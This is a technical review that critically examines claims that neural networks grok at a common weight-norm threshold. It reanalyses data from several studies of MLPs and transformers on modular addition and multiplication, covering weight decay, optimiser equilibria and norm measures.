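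The timescale of weight decay, 1/(ηλ), is about right for modular addition. With p = 97, η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, it is five million steps. A two-layer ReLU network trained with these settings fitted the training data within a million steps and took roughly ten times as long to generalise.

The theory also predicts that long training can make a network worse. Lyu and colleagues trained two-layer linear networks on two classification problems. In the first, the label depended on only 3 of 100,000 inputs, and the network grokked. In the second, they chose data that suited the kernel predictor. Test accuracy reached 100% early, then fell to nearly 50% after the transition, which they call "misgrokking". Both networks started with large weights and trained with weight decay, so whether the late solution generalises better depends on the data.

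### Norm minimisation after fitting the data

More recent work describes the slow phase of training without requiring a large initial norm. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that gradient descent with very small steps and very weak decay has two phases. The parameters first move almost as they would without weight decay, until they fit the data. After a time of about 1/λ, they drift along the set of parameters that fit:

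dθ/dt = −λ P(θ) θ

P(θ) keeps only the part of the motion along directions in which the training loss is flat. The norm falls throughout this drift, which ends where no small move along the zero-loss set can reduce the norm further. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) argues that training follows the direction that reduces the norm fastest among those that keep the training loss at zero.

That paper's example is a model with three weights, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, that has to learn to add three numbers from one training example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit the training example. From every starting point, the model first reached such a fit and then moved straight to (1, 1, 1), the fit with the smallest norm, which also adds any other three numbers correctly. The final norm is √3, or about 1.73, regardless of the initial norm, but it depends on the size of the task, since the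 same model with n weights would end at a norm of √n.

A linear model also shows why the norm at grokking might look like a threshold. During the slow phase, its squared norm follows

V(t) = V_min + A e^(−2λt)

where V_min belongs to the fit with the smallest norm and A is the initial excess. If that fit is the correct one, the test error shrinks in proportion to the excess. Suppose that V_min = 300 and A = 3,600, and that grokking means reducing the test error to 1% of its starting value. V is then 336 at grokking, so the norm is 18.3, compared with a final value of 17.3. Runs with similar values of V_min and A would all grok near 18.3, although nothing special happens at that norm. A stricter definition of grokking would move it closer to 17.3.

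Boursier and colleagues point out that their theorem does not by itself imply a lower test loss. The theorem also excludes classification problems that the network can solve perfectly, such as modular addition with cross-entropy, because without weight decay the parameters would grow forever on them. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that most large modern networks use AdamW's form of weight decay, which does not fit the classical interpretation of weight decay as a penalty on the loss. Because AdamW also rescales the gradient steps, its path need not be the one on which the norm falls fastest.

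### Equilibrium norms

The norm stops falling when gradient steps rebuild the weights as fast as weight decay shrinks them. In full-batch gradient descent, where every step uses all the training data, this balance requires ∇L = −λθ. A simple case shows what sets the resulting norm. Take a homogeneous network with H = 2 and a loss of e^(−q), where q is the margin by which the network gets an example right. If every training example has the margin q = aV, then a measures the network's efficiency. Training minimises e^(−aV) + (λ/2)V, which gives

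V = (1/a) ln(2a/λ)

With efficiency a = 0.05 and weight decay λ = 0.001, the equilibrium norm is 9.6. Reducing λ to a tenth raises it to 11.8, and doubling a instead lowers it to 7.3. The learning rate does not affect the norm. If λ is greater than 2a, all the weights shrink to zero.

Truong, Truong and colleagues found something similar when they replaced AdamW with SGD while keeping η = 0.001 and λ = 1. In all five runs, V fell to about 0.00004 and the network never fitted its training data. With AdamW, V ended near 233. The equilibrium norm can therefore depend heavily on the optimiser.

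Most training uses small random batches of data, and the resulting noise in the gradient also keeps the weights from shrinking to zero. For AdamW, a rough formula follows if successive gradients are independent noise. Because AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size, the steps then add about η² per parameter to V, while weight decay removes 2ηλV. For N parameters, the two balance at V = ηN/(2λ), or

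RMS norm = √(η / 2λ)

This gives V ≈ 110 for the AdamW transformer of Truong, Truong and colleagues, which has about 221,000 weights. That is roughly half the measured value, and the rest presumably comes from gradients that consistently rebuild the weights the network needs.

For η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the settings of one of Manir and Rupa's transformer runs, the formula gives an RMS norm of 0.022. They report the same value as common across networks, but the match may be a coincidence. For their transformer with λ = 5, the formula gives 0.010, while the recorded norm at grokking was about 0.016. The formula also does not apply to networks trained with SGD. Still, it suggests that AdamW networks could have similar norms simply because they share the same η and λ.

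The formula does not apply to full-batch training, which has no sampling noise. Without that noise, each weight θ settles only if λθ is equal and opposite to the average of AdamW's rescaled gradient, m/(√v + ε). A gradient that always has the same sign would push a weight to 1/λ or −1/λ, far larger in magnitude than the typical weights in these networks. A weight can settle at a smaller value only if its gradient keeps changing sign or becomes as small as ε, so the equilibrium norm depends on the details of the run.

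### Architecture and activation function

| Theory | Networks covered | Effect of architecture and activation function on the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | any; tested on MLPs, transformers, and recurrent and graph networks | no formula; w_c has to be measured for each network |
| Truong, Truong and colleagues | networks that are nearly linear in their parameters once they fit the data | V_post is measured; for a one-layer transformer, the theory expects it to grow in proportion to p |
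| Varma and colleagues | any network with competing circuits | both can change a circuit's efficiency |
| Lyu and colleagues | smooth, homogeneous networks | the norm at the transition is of the order of ‖θ₀‖ |
| Boursier and colleagues | smooth networks on regression tasks | both change which parameters fit the data, and so the smallest norm among them |

Lyu and colleagues' theorem requires a smooth, homogeneous network, so it covers none of the ReLU, GELU and tanh networks that Manir and Rupa compare. ReLU networks can be homogeneous, but ReLU has a kink at zero. GELU and tanh are smooth, but multiplying their inputs by c does not multiply their outputs by a fixed power of c. Boursier and colleagues' theorem allows GELU and tanh, but not cross-entropy loss on a task that the network can solve perfectly.

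Circuit efficiency gives reasons to expect different norms in different networks. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the scores requires increasing all the weights by 41% if there are two layers, but only by 19% if there are four. In a tanh network, the activations can't exceed 1, so beyond a certain point the scores can grow only through the output layer. A common norm across these networks would therefore need some other explanation. The noise formula for AdamW gives a norm that doesn't depend on the architecture or activation function, but it changes with the learning rate and weight decay.

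## The experiment that reported one threshold across architectures and activations

The main evidence that very different networks grok at the same norm comes from Manir and Rupa's March 2026 study. Most of the paper concerns the grokking delay, which they measured for several depths, architectures, activation functions and strengths of weight decay, usually with three to five random seeds per setting. They tracked the norm in only one of the paper's eight experiments, with a single run per configuration.

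### Networks and training

All the runs on addition modulo 97 use the same random split of the table, with 20% of the cells used for training. Each step uses the whole training set, so the gradient has no sampling noise. The noise formula for AdamW therefore cannot explain the common norm.

The MLPs have two or four hidden layers, and Manir and Rupa trained them using SGD with a momentum of 0.9. The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads, an embedding size of 512 and a feedforward part of 2,048 GELU units. It averages its output over the two positions and converts the average into 97 scores. It was the only network in the norm experiment trained with AdamW, at a learning rate of 0.001.

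No MLP used AdamW and no transformer used SGD, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of the optimiser. If the two shifted the norm in opposite directions, the shifts could cancel and make the norm look the same for both architectures. The paper lists this among its limitations.

### Delays across activation functions and strengths of weight decay

Manir and Rupa compared GELU, ReLU and tanh in four-layer MLPs under two sets of settings, with five runs for each combination. At width 256, with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.002, no GELU networks grokked. Two ReLU networks and three tanh networks did, after mean delays of about 266,000 and 243,000 steps. At width 512, with η = 0.03 and λ = 0.0005, all five GELU networks grokked after 45,600 steps on average, and all five ReLU networks after 197,000. Only two tanh networks grokked, after 188,000 steps on average. Manir and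 Rupa attribute the GELU failures at width 256 to weight decay too strong for the network to fit its training data.

Under SGD with learning rate η and momentum β, weight decay alone shrinks a weight by a factor of about 2.7 in (1 − β)/(ηλ) steps, a period called the decay interval. In the four-layer GELU network of width 512, the mean delay was 6.6 decay intervals at λ = 0.0001, 6.8 at λ = 0.0005 and 7.6 at λ = 0.001, so the delay in steps was close to inversely proportional to λ.

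This regularity casts doubt on the lower edge of what the paper calls a "Goldilocks" range of weight decay. At λ = 0.00001, one interval lasts 333,000 steps, so the 400,000-step limit ended the runs after 1.2 intervals. A delay of seven intervals would have taken 2.3 million steps. The runs at that setting may have failed only because they were too short. This doubt does not apply to the upper edge, because at λ = 0.002 the networks could not fit the training data at all.

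The transformer did not follow the same rule. Its mean delay over three seeds was 35,000 steps at λ = 0.5, 44,000 at λ = 1, 65,000 at λ = 2 and 24,000 at λ = 5. With five seeds, the means at λ = 1 and λ = 5 were both 50,800 steps, with standard deviations of about 23,000 and 39,000. If the transformer grokked as soon as weight decay reduced its norm to a fixed value, a fivefold increase in λ should have cut the delay to roughly a fifth.

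### Norms at grokking in six runs

For the norm experiment, Manir and Rupa trained six networks and recorded the RMS norm every 2,000 steps:

| Network | λ | Grokking delay (steps) | RMS norm at start | RMS norm at grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, width 256, 2 hidden layers, GELU | 0.002 | 32,000 | 0.372 | 0.0695 |
| MLP, width 512, 4 hidden layers, GELU | 0.0005 | 54,000 | 0.209 | 0.0236 |
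| MLP, width 512, 4 hidden layers, GELU | 0.001 | 26,000 | 0.209 | 0.0225 |
| MLP, width 512, 4 hidden layers, ReLU | 0.0005 | 180,000 | 0.209 | 0.0219 |
| Transformer, width 512 | 1 | 58,000 | 0.126 | 0.0254 |
| Transformer, width 512 | 5 | 12,000 | 0.120 | 0.0160 |

The five networks of width 512 have a mean norm at grokking of 0.0219 and a standard deviation of 0.0032, which gives a coefficient of variation (CV) of 14.5%. The paper divides the sum of squared deviations by five, and dividing by four, the usual correction for a small sample, raises the CV to 16.2%.

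Manir and Rupa conclude that the width of a network sets its threshold, while architecture, activation function and optimiser do not affect it. Their main evidence is that the ReLU network and the GELU network with λ = 0.001 grokked at nearly the same norm, although the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long. On their reading, the activation function controls how fast weight decay brings the norm down to the threshold, and the generalising solution "becomes accessible" only once the norm is below it.

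The evidence that the threshold doesn't depend on the activation function comes only from ReLU and GELU, which are similar in shape and almost equal for large inputs. The norm experiment didn't include a tanh network. Tanh would have been a harder test, since its outputs can't exceed 1 and a tanh network may need a different distribution of weights to produce large scores.

The agreement is also much closer within the MLPs than between architectures. The three MLPs of width 512 have a CV of 3%, but they differ only in activation function and in λ, which varies by a factor of two. The two transformers lie on either side of them, 16% above the overall mean at λ = 1 and 27% below it at λ = 5. The transformers' settings differ only in λ, yet the norm at grokking was 37% lower at the higher value. According to the paper's account, λ should change how long a network takes to reach the threshold,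 but not the threshold itself.

One pair of runs isn't enough to settle this. The transformer with λ = 5 grokked after 12,000 steps, far sooner than the five-seed mean of 50,800 at the same setting, so its norm may be unusual too. But the case for a common value is also weaker without several seeds per network, because nobody can compare the differences between configurations with the ordinary variation within one.

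Even less evidence supports the role of width. The only network of width 256 also has fewer layers, a lower learning rate and stronger weight decay than the wider MLPs, and any of these could have changed its norm. The paper also treats width as a stand-in for the number of parameters, but the transformer has nearly three times as many parameters as an MLP of the same width.

### ReLU and GELU at equal weight decay

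The 6.9-fold difference in delay combines the effects of changing the activation and changing λ, which was 0.0005 for the ReLU network and 0.001 for the GELU network. When both have λ = 0.0005, the delays are 180,000 steps for ReLU and 54,000 for GELU, a 3.3-fold difference. Doubling λ for the GELU network accounts for the remaining factor of 2.1.

Other results in the paper support the lower figure. Over five seeds at λ = 0.0005, ReLU networks took 4.3 times as long as GELU networks. In two runs at λ = 0.001 that Manir and Rupa trained to examine the embeddings, the delays were 80,000 and 26,000 steps, a ratio of 3.1. On multiplication modulo 97, also at λ = 0.001, the five-seed ratio was 3.8. The activation function therefore changes the delay by a factor of three to four. Truong, Doan and colleagues repeat the 6.9-fold figure in their summary without mentioning the difference in weight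 decay.

With λ matched, the ReLU network grokked at a norm of 0.0219 and the GELU network at 0.0236, a gap of 7%, compared with 3% for the pair the paper chose. This is small beside the difference in delay, so timing still varies much more than the norm, though the contrast is weaker. The paper calls the two norms "identical", but they are not, and the 7% difference could reflect the activation function, the random seed or the 2,000 steps between readings.

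The runs that Manir and Rupa trained to examine the embeddings also suggest that the two activation functions lead to similar solutions. They decomposed each embedding table into waves of different frequencies across the numbers 0 to 96. After grokking, the five strongest frequencies held 74.7% of the total energy in the GELU MLP and 75.6% in the ReLU MLP, compared with 98.5% in the transformer. If the norm at grokking reflects the solution a network learned, we would expect the two MLPs to have similar norms, but we would have less reason to expect the transformer to match them.

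### Conversion to total norms

The total norm is the RMS norm multiplied by √N, where N is the number of parameters. This conversion is calculated from Manir and Rupa's figures and does not appear in their paper. It uses parameter counts of about 181,000 for the narrower MLP, 1.15 million for the wider MLPs and 3.25 million for the transformer.

| Network | λ | Total norm at start | Total norm at grokking |
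|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, width 256, GELU | 0.002 | 158 | 29.6 |
| MLP, width 512, GELU | 0.0005 | 224 | 25.3 |
| MLP, width 512, GELU | 0.001 | 224 | 24.1 |
| MLP, width 512, ReLU | 0.0005 | 224 | 23.5 |
| Transformer | 1 | 227 | 45.8 |
| Transformer | 5 | 216 | 28.9 |

The network of width 256 had an RMS norm about three times that of the wider MLPs, but its total norm is only 17% to 26% higher, so it is no longer an outlier. Most of the apparent effect of width comes from dividing by √N. The transformer with λ = 1 is now the outlier, with a total norm almost twice that of the wider MLPs. The CV of the five networks of width 512 rises from 14.5% for RMS norm to about 28% for total norm.

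Across all six networks, the CV is about 60% for the RMS norm and 26% for the total norm, so the RMS norm gives closer agreement only when the narrower network is excluded.

Whether the norms converge or diverge during training also depends on the measure. The five wider networks start with total norms within about 5% of one another, because their embedding tables are the same size and dominate the norm at initialisation. By the grokking step, their total norms have moved apart. Their RMS norms start with a CV of 24%, because the transformer has a similar total norm but more parameters, and end closer together.

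Manir and Rupa explain the outlier at width 256 by arguing that a network with fewer parameters needs a larger norm per parameter to have the same capacity. If so, the total norm should be roughly constant, and a network with more parameters should have a smaller RMS norm. A total norm of 24, typical of the wider MLPs, would give the transformer an RMS norm of 0.013, but the recorded values are 0.025 and 0.016. The explanation fits the narrower MLP reasonably well but fails for the transformer with λ = 1.

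This does not show that the total norm is the correct measure. The theories that predict a characteristic norm give no reason to expect either measure to be equal across architectures, and the choice of measure determines which network looks exceptional. A claim of universality would be stronger if it held for both measures, or if its proponents had chosen one on theoretical grounds before seeing the data.

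### Time spent near the final norm

According to Manir and Rupa, a ReLU network groks late because its norm takes longer to reach the threshold. One can roughly check this by calculating how long weight decay alone would take to bring each norm from its starting value to its value at grokking. That time is the decay interval, which is 1/(ηλ) steps for AdamW, multiplied by ln(initial norm / norm at grokking).

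The ratio of norms is the same for RMS and total norms. For the ReLU network, η = 0.03, λ = 0.0005 and β = 0.9, so the decay interval is 6,667 steps. The norm fell by a factor of 9.5. Multiplying the decay interval by the natural logarithm of that factor, 2.26, gives an estimated time of about 15,000 steps.

| Network | λ | Time with weight decay alone (steps) | Grokking delay (steps) | Delay divided by estimate |
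|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, width 256, GELU | 0.002 | 8,400 | 32,000 | 4 |
| MLP, width 512, GELU | 0.0005 | 14,500 | 54,000 | 4 |
| MLP, width 512, GELU | 0.001 | 7,400 | 26,000 | 4 |
| MLP, width 512, ReLU | 0.0005 | 15,000 | 180,000 | 12 |
| Transformer | 1 | 1,600 | 58,000 | 36 |
| Transformer | 5 | 400 | 12,000 | 30 |

The estimates run from the start of training, while the delays run from the memorisation step. The difference hardly matters because these networks usually memorised within 2,000 to 4,000 steps.

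The estimated times for SGD assume that momentum also acts on the weight decay, as in PyTorch's standard SGD. If the training code had applied the decay separately, the estimates would be ten times larger. The GELU network with λ = 0.0005 would then have needed about 145,000 steps to reach a norm that it actually reached within about 56,000, so the assumption is probably right.

These times are lower bounds, because gradient steps can keep the norm from falling as fast. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce its cross-entropy further by making all its scores larger, which it can easily do by increasing its weights. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this direction of change "naïve loss minimization". They found that in networks trained without weight decay, it dominates the gradient after the network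 has fitted its training data. The same effect would slow the decline of the norm in Manir and Rupa's networks.

The long delays therefore have two possible explanations. The gradient may have slowed the decline of the ReLU network's norm so much that the norm approached 0.0219 only around the grokking step, in which case its average rate of decline would have been about 8% of the rate under weight decay alone. Or the norm may have fallen early and stayed near its final value for most of the delay.

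The paper describes a rapid decay towards a "low plateau" in all six runs, which fits an early fall in the norm better than a steady one over 180,000 steps. The case for an early fall is even stronger in the transformers, because weight decay alone could have brought the norm down to its final value before the first reading at step 2,000. In the run with λ = 5, those 2,000 steps contain ten decay intervals.

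If the ReLU network spent 100,000 steps or more near 0.022 before it generalised, reaching that norm was not sufficient for generalisation. The activation function would have changed how long the network stayed on the plateau, and the paper's explanation, that it changes how fast the network approaches that norm, would be wrong. The norms at grokking would still agree because the curve is flat there.

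The logged data could distinguish between the two explanations. The GELU network with λ = 0.0005 grokked at about step 56,000. If the matching ReLU network already had a norm near 0.022 at that step, the threshold cannot explain why it needed more than 120,000 further steps. A norm still well above 0.022 would support the paper's explanation. Readers can check this in the paper's plot of the norm over training for all six runs, since its table lists only the norms at the start and at grokking.

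A network can keep learning while its norm is constant. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, studied how gradient steps and weight decay balance under several optimisers. At equilibrium, a neuron's weight vector keeps a nearly constant length but continues to turn, and its direction determines which input patterns the neuron responds to. They stress that this balance comes from the geometry of the updates and can occur before the loss converges. For AdamW, they predict that any excess in the squared norm shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/(2ηλ) steps, which is 500 steps for the transformer with λ = 1. Their derivation assumes that sampling noise dominates the gradient, so these numbers may not hold for full-batch training, but the general point that learning can continue at a constant norm does not depend on that assumption.

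An equilibrium would also explain why doubling λ lowered the norm by only 5% in the GELU networks, since an equilibrium norm can depend only logarithmically on λ. Truong, Doan and colleagues likewise describe the norms at grokking in their networks as consistent with an equilibrium set by weight decay.

One of the study's two authors has since interpreted a similar threshold this way. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) examines neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the last hidden layer's outputs for all examples of a class converge on a single point. For a given network and dataset, the average length of these outputs at the onset of collapse had a CV below 8%. When their length was artificially changed, training restored it to the same value, and the timing of collapse did not change significantly. Rupa therefore treats the threshold as a landmark of the collapsed state,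 not its cause.

That paper still repeats the original claim about grokking, that the activation function changes the rate but not the threshold. But Rupa found that the activation function shifted the threshold in neural collapse, which is a reason to be cautious about extending the ReLU and GELU result to tanh.

### Support from earlier work

Manir and Rupa present their result as support for a "weight-norm-threshold account of grokking" and cite two papers for it. Liu and colleagues did propose such an account, but Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue against it in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. That paper has a section titled "Weight Norm and Weight Decay cannot Explain Grokking", and its counterexamples are networks that grok without weight decay while their norm rises.

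Kumar and colleagues attribute grokking to a late change from lazy training to learning new features. In lazy training, the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. Lyu and colleagues derive a similar transition for networks with large initial weights.

On this account, a large initial norm delays generalisation because it makes the network lazy. Multiplying the network's outputs by a large constant has the same effect without changing the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues varied this constant to lengthen or remove the grokking delay, including in a one-layer transformer on modular addition. They explicitly reject the view that generalising solutions always have smaller norms.

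They think weight decay still plays a role because it disturbs the balance between weights that lazy training requires, which pushes the network to learn new features sooner. This could explain why stronger weight decay shortened the delay in Manir and Rupa's MLPs, but it does not imply that the networks must reach a particular norm.

Manir and Rupa also credit Kumar and colleagues with identifying a gradient component that opposes generalisation, which they call "negative learning momentum", and with a version of SGD that removes it. Both ideas match the work of Prieto and colleagues, who use NLM to mean naïve loss minimization. Their modified optimisers remove the part of the gradient that points along the current weights, and the networks then generalise with little or no delay. But Prieto and colleagues conclude that a falling weight norm is not necessary for grokking. Of the work that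 Manir and Rupa cite for the role of the norm, only that of Liu and colleagues supports a threshold.

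## Norms recorded when weight decay, task and network size change

Manir and Rupa's six runs differ in several settings at once, so they can't show which one changes the norm. Three other studies from 2026 varied the settings more systematically and found that some barely affect the norm at grokking, while others shift it a lot.

### An MLP with one setting changed at a time

Truong, Doan and colleagues trained an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 GELU units on addition modulo p. They used full-batch AdamW and 12 to 16 seeds, with learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 1 except when they varied these settings.

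The amount of training data made almost no difference to the norm at grokking. For p = 59, the norm was 56.4, 55.9, 54.8, 55.1 and 55.7 when the training set held 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 65% of the table. The CV was about 1%, with no steady trend.

The learning rate mattered even less, at least under strong weight decay. At λ = 3, the norm was 48.9, 48.7 and 49.1 across a tenfold range of η, although the grokking step changed sevenfold. But this is weak evidence for a threshold. In full-batch training with small steps, the learning rate mainly changes how fast the weights move, because ten steps at η = 0.001 move them about as far as one step at η = 0.01. The network passes through nearly the same states at either rate, so any event in training would happen at nearly the same norm.

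Changing the amount of data changes the training path, so a constant norm across amounts of data is stronger evidence for a universal norm. But the norm could also be constant just because it had almost levelled off by the time the networks grokked. At p = 59 and λ = 1, these networks grokked after roughly 4,000 steps, four times the weight decay timescale, 1/(ηλ).

The norm rose as weight decay fell, from about 49 at λ = 3 to 55 at λ = 1 and 63 at λ = 0.3, a 29% increase for a tenfold drop in λ. This counts against Manir and Rupa's version of the hypothesis. It also shows that a moderately tight cluster is weak evidence of a common value. The three norms shift steadily with λ, yet their coefficient of variation is 10%, lower than the 14.5% that Manir and Rupa offer as evidence of a common value.

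The modulus had a larger effect:

| Modulus p | Total norm at grokking | RMS norm at grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 42 | 0.15 |
| 41 | 48 | 0.17 |
| 59 | 55 | 0.19 |
| 79 | 61 | 0.20 |
| 97 | 67 | 0.21 |

The RMS values are calculated using the network's dimensions and do not appear in the paper. A larger modulus adds rows to the embedding table and columns to the output layer, so some growth in the total norm is unsurprising. But the RMS norm also grew, by 38%, so the extra parameters don't account for all of the growth. The networks had the same architecture, optimiser and weight decay, but grokked at clearly different norms on both measures. This refutes the strongest version of the hypothesis, that all networks grok at the same norm.

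The total norm grew roughly as p^0.38. In a separate set of free runs with p between 31 and 71, the exponent was 0.44 for the total norm and 0.47 for the embedding table alone. If each number needs an internal code of fixed length, the table's squared norm grows in proportion to p, so its norm grows as p^0.5, which is close to the measured 0.47.

### Weight decay in a one-layer transformer

Truong, Truong and colleagues ran similar sweeps on a one-layer transformer, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and random batches of 512 examples. They report the squared norm at memorisation and a second value, V_post, which they describe as the squared norm "after grokking" without saying at which step they measured it. V_post is probably the squared norm at the end of each run, since they also list it for settings at which no run grokked.

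Here are the results for addition modulo 97, with square roots taken to give total norms:

| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean grokking step | Norm at memorisation | Norm at end of run | Ratio of end to memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 122 | 123 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 121 | 109 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 116 | 44.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 101 | 31.1 | 0.31 |
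| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 79 | 23.8 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 51 | 16.3 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 15.2 | – |

When λ rose from 0.1 to 1, the transformer's squared norm, V_post, fell from 1,942 to 266, so its norm fell by a factor of 2.7. The same change in λ moved the MLP's norm at grokking by only 29%. The two quantities differ because the transformer's norm kept falling after the network had generalised.

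The balance between weight decay and noisy AdamW steps could explain most of the shift in the transformer's norm. The rough noise formula, RMS norm = √(η/2λ), predicts that the norm falls by a factor of 3.2 when λ rises tenfold. It gives total norms of 33 at λ = 0.1 and 10.5 at λ = 1, somewhat below the measured 44 and 16. If this balance sets the norm, the norm would depend on λ in this way whether or not grokking had a threshold.

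The failures at the two ends of the sweep have different explanations. Truong, Truong and colleagues attribute those at λ = 0.001 and 0.01 to the lack of a gap between the norm at memorisation and the later norm. The gap was missing because the runs were too short for one to open. They lasted only 15,000 steps, and at λ = 0.01 weight decay alone needs 100,000 steps to shrink a weight by a factor of 2.7.

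At λ = 5, no run grokked, and the paper gives no norm at memorisation. The networks ended at a norm of 15.2, slightly below the 16.3 of the networks that grokked at λ = 1, so a small norm was not enough for grokking. The largest λ that allows grokking also depends on the network, since Manir and Rupa's wider transformer grokked at λ = 5 with the same learning rate.

At λ = 2, only three of the ten runs grokked, after more than 40,000 steps on average. The mean final norm was 24.5, higher than at λ = 1 even though the decay was twice as strong. Varma and colleagues' theory of circuit efficiency may explain this. Under that theory, a network that has not found the general rule needs larger weights to fit its training data, so the seven failed runs would have raised the mean if it covers all ten. If so, the norm at λ = 1 is low partly because of generalisation.

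This transformer also differs from the MLP in its learning-rate sweep, where grokking time did not scale inversely with η. Lowering η from 0.001 to 0.0001 raised the mean grokking step from 1,760 to about 100,000, a factor of 57, whereas inverse scaling would give a factor of 10. With random batches, the learning rate also affects how much noise each step adds, so changing it alters the path of training as well as its speed. The paper gives grokking steps but no norms for this sweep, so the MLP's constant norm across learning rates may not hold for this transformer.

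### Seven moduli and modular multiplication

Truong, Truong and colleagues also varied the modulus p with λ fixed at 1, running seven seeds for each value. They then replaced addition with multiplication, with five seeds each. The last two columns below give estimates of the norm at the grokking step, based on the assumption that the squared norm decayed exponentially from its value at memorisation towards V_post. The estimates for addition use the mean decay rate the paper reports, and those for multiplication use the separate rates it reports.

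| Task and modulus | Grokking delay (steps) | Norm at memorisation | Norm at end of run | Ratio of end to memorisation | Estimated norm at grokking | Estimated ratio at grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 53 | 2,086 | 73.3 | 13.7 | 0.19 | 21 | 0.29 |
| Addition, 67 | 1,715 | 73.9 | 14.8 | 0.20 | 26 | 0.35 |
| Addition, 89 | 1,328 | 68.2 | 16.6 | 0.24 | 30 | 0.44 |
| Addition, 97 | 950 | 65.6 | 17.5 | 0.27 | 36 | 0.55 |
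| Addition, 101 | 942 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 0.27 | 36 | 0.55 |
| Addition, 113 | 671 | 60.4 | 19.7 | 0.33 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Addition, 127 | 585 | 56.6 | 20.7 | 0.37 | 40 | 0.71 |
| Multiplication, 53 | 4,280 | 102.1 | 16.0 | 0.16 | 16 | 0.16 |
| Multiplication, 67 | 4,040 | 96.6 | 17.5 | 0.18 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Multiplication, 89 | 3,440 | 94.1 | 19.7 | 0.21 | 21 | 0.22 |
| Multiplication, 97 | 3,320 | 98.1 | 19.8 | 0.20 | 21 | 0.22 |

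For addition, the norm at the end of the run grew by 51% as p rose from 53 to 127. The squared norm stayed close to 3.3 times p, in line with the paper's theory that it grows in proportion to p. The noise formula can't explain this growth, because it depends on p only through the number of parameters, which would raise the norm by about 4%. Much of the dependence on λ may therefore come from the optimiser's balance, and the dependence on p from the task.

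The norm at memorisation, by contrast, fell from 73 to 57. Truong, Truong and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited width, since p approaches the embedding size of 128. The norm may also have fallen because weight decay had longer to act, as networks took 250 steps to memorise at p = 53 and 1,086 steps at p = 127. In the earlier set of ten runs, the one network that memorised late also had an unusually low norm when it did.

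Multiplication gave end norms 13% to 18% higher than addition at the same modulus, and far higher norms at memorisation. The paper attributes this to the "richer combinatorial structure" of multiplication tables. But for a prime p, every nonzero number is a power of a single number g, and multiplying two powers of g adds their exponents modulo p − 1. Apart from the row and column for zero, the multiplication table is therefore an addition table with new labels, and the network receives only arbitrary symbols. Manir and Rupa left out zero, and their MLPs had similar mean delays on the two tasks, 26,800 steps for addition and 24,800 for multiplication.

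The large gap in the transformer's norms must then come from the cells that involve zero, about 2% of the table at p = 97, or from some difference in how the networks were set up. Small changes in set-up can affect the norm. In the same paper, the squared norm at memorisation on the same addition task rose from about 3,700 to 5,600 when an equals sign was added as a third input symbol.

Rough estimates, based on average delays and fitted curves, suggest that at p = 97 the transformer grokked at a weight norm of about 36 on addition and 21 on multiplication. The two tasks are nearly equivalent, so a gap this large makes it unlikely that the architecture, optimiser and weight decay alone determine the norm at which grokking happens.

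### Kataria's ratio

Dividing by the norm at memorisation might remove some of these differences, and would do so if Kataria's conjectured ratio of 0.3 to 0.5 held. The conjecture comes from a sweep of MLPs with two hidden ReLU layers, trained with full-batch AdamW. The sweep covered addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, three widths, and four values each of training fraction, learning rate and weight decay, with one seed for each of the 384 configurations. Of the 356 runs that finished without diverging, 297 grokked.

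Kataria tracked the norm in only 20 configurations, chosen to include fast, medium and slow grokking. Six had almost no delay, so the median ratio of 0.42 comes from the other 14. The conjecture requires the ratio to stay the same when width, data or weight decay changes, and the pooled figures do not show whether it does.

The paper proposes that the ratio is roughly the same for every configuration, but also that the amount of training data controls "how much compression is needed". If more data reduces the compression a network needs, the ratio cannot be constant. In the full sweep, doubling the training data cut the number of steps before grokking to about a quarter.

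Kataria reports that the norm at memorisation does not predict the grokking step (rank correlation 0.06), but that the rate at which the norm falls does. The paper gives no correlation for the rate, and its appendix lists a correlation above 0.5 only as a prediction. Even a strong correlation would fit other explanations, since stronger weight decay both shrinks the norm faster and shortens the delay before grokking.

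The transformer sweeps offer an outside test of Kataria's range. The ratios in the two tables above were calculated from the published averages, and neither paper reports them. Across the values of λ at which every run grokked, the ratio was 0.30 to 0.38, which is inside Kataria's range. It was 0.19 to 0.37 across the seven moduli and 0.16 to 0.21 for multiplication, mostly below the range.

These figures are not directly comparable because the two papers measure the norm at different times. Kataria uses the norm at the grokking step, while V_post appears to come from the end of the run, when the norm is lower. Using the estimated norms at grokking corrects for this but widens the disagreement. For addition, the estimated ratio rises from 0.29 at p = 53 to 0.71 at p = 127, while for multiplication it stays between 0.16 and 0.22. No single ratio fits these transformers, although one could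 hold for the MLPs that Kataria studied.

The ratio probably depends on λ, despite the apparent agreement across the λ sweep. At p = 97 and λ = 1, the norm at memorisation is 51 in the λ sweep but 66 in the modulus sweep, probably because the λ sweep took readings less often. The mean grokking steps are consistent with readings every 500 steps in the λ sweep and every 50 in the modulus sweep, so the λ sweep would have recorded memorisation later, after the norm had dropped further. With the modulus sweep's figures, the ratio at λ = 1 is 0.27. At λ = 0.1, weight decay alone removes only about 5% of the norm in 500 steps, so the ratio of 0.38 there should be nearly right.

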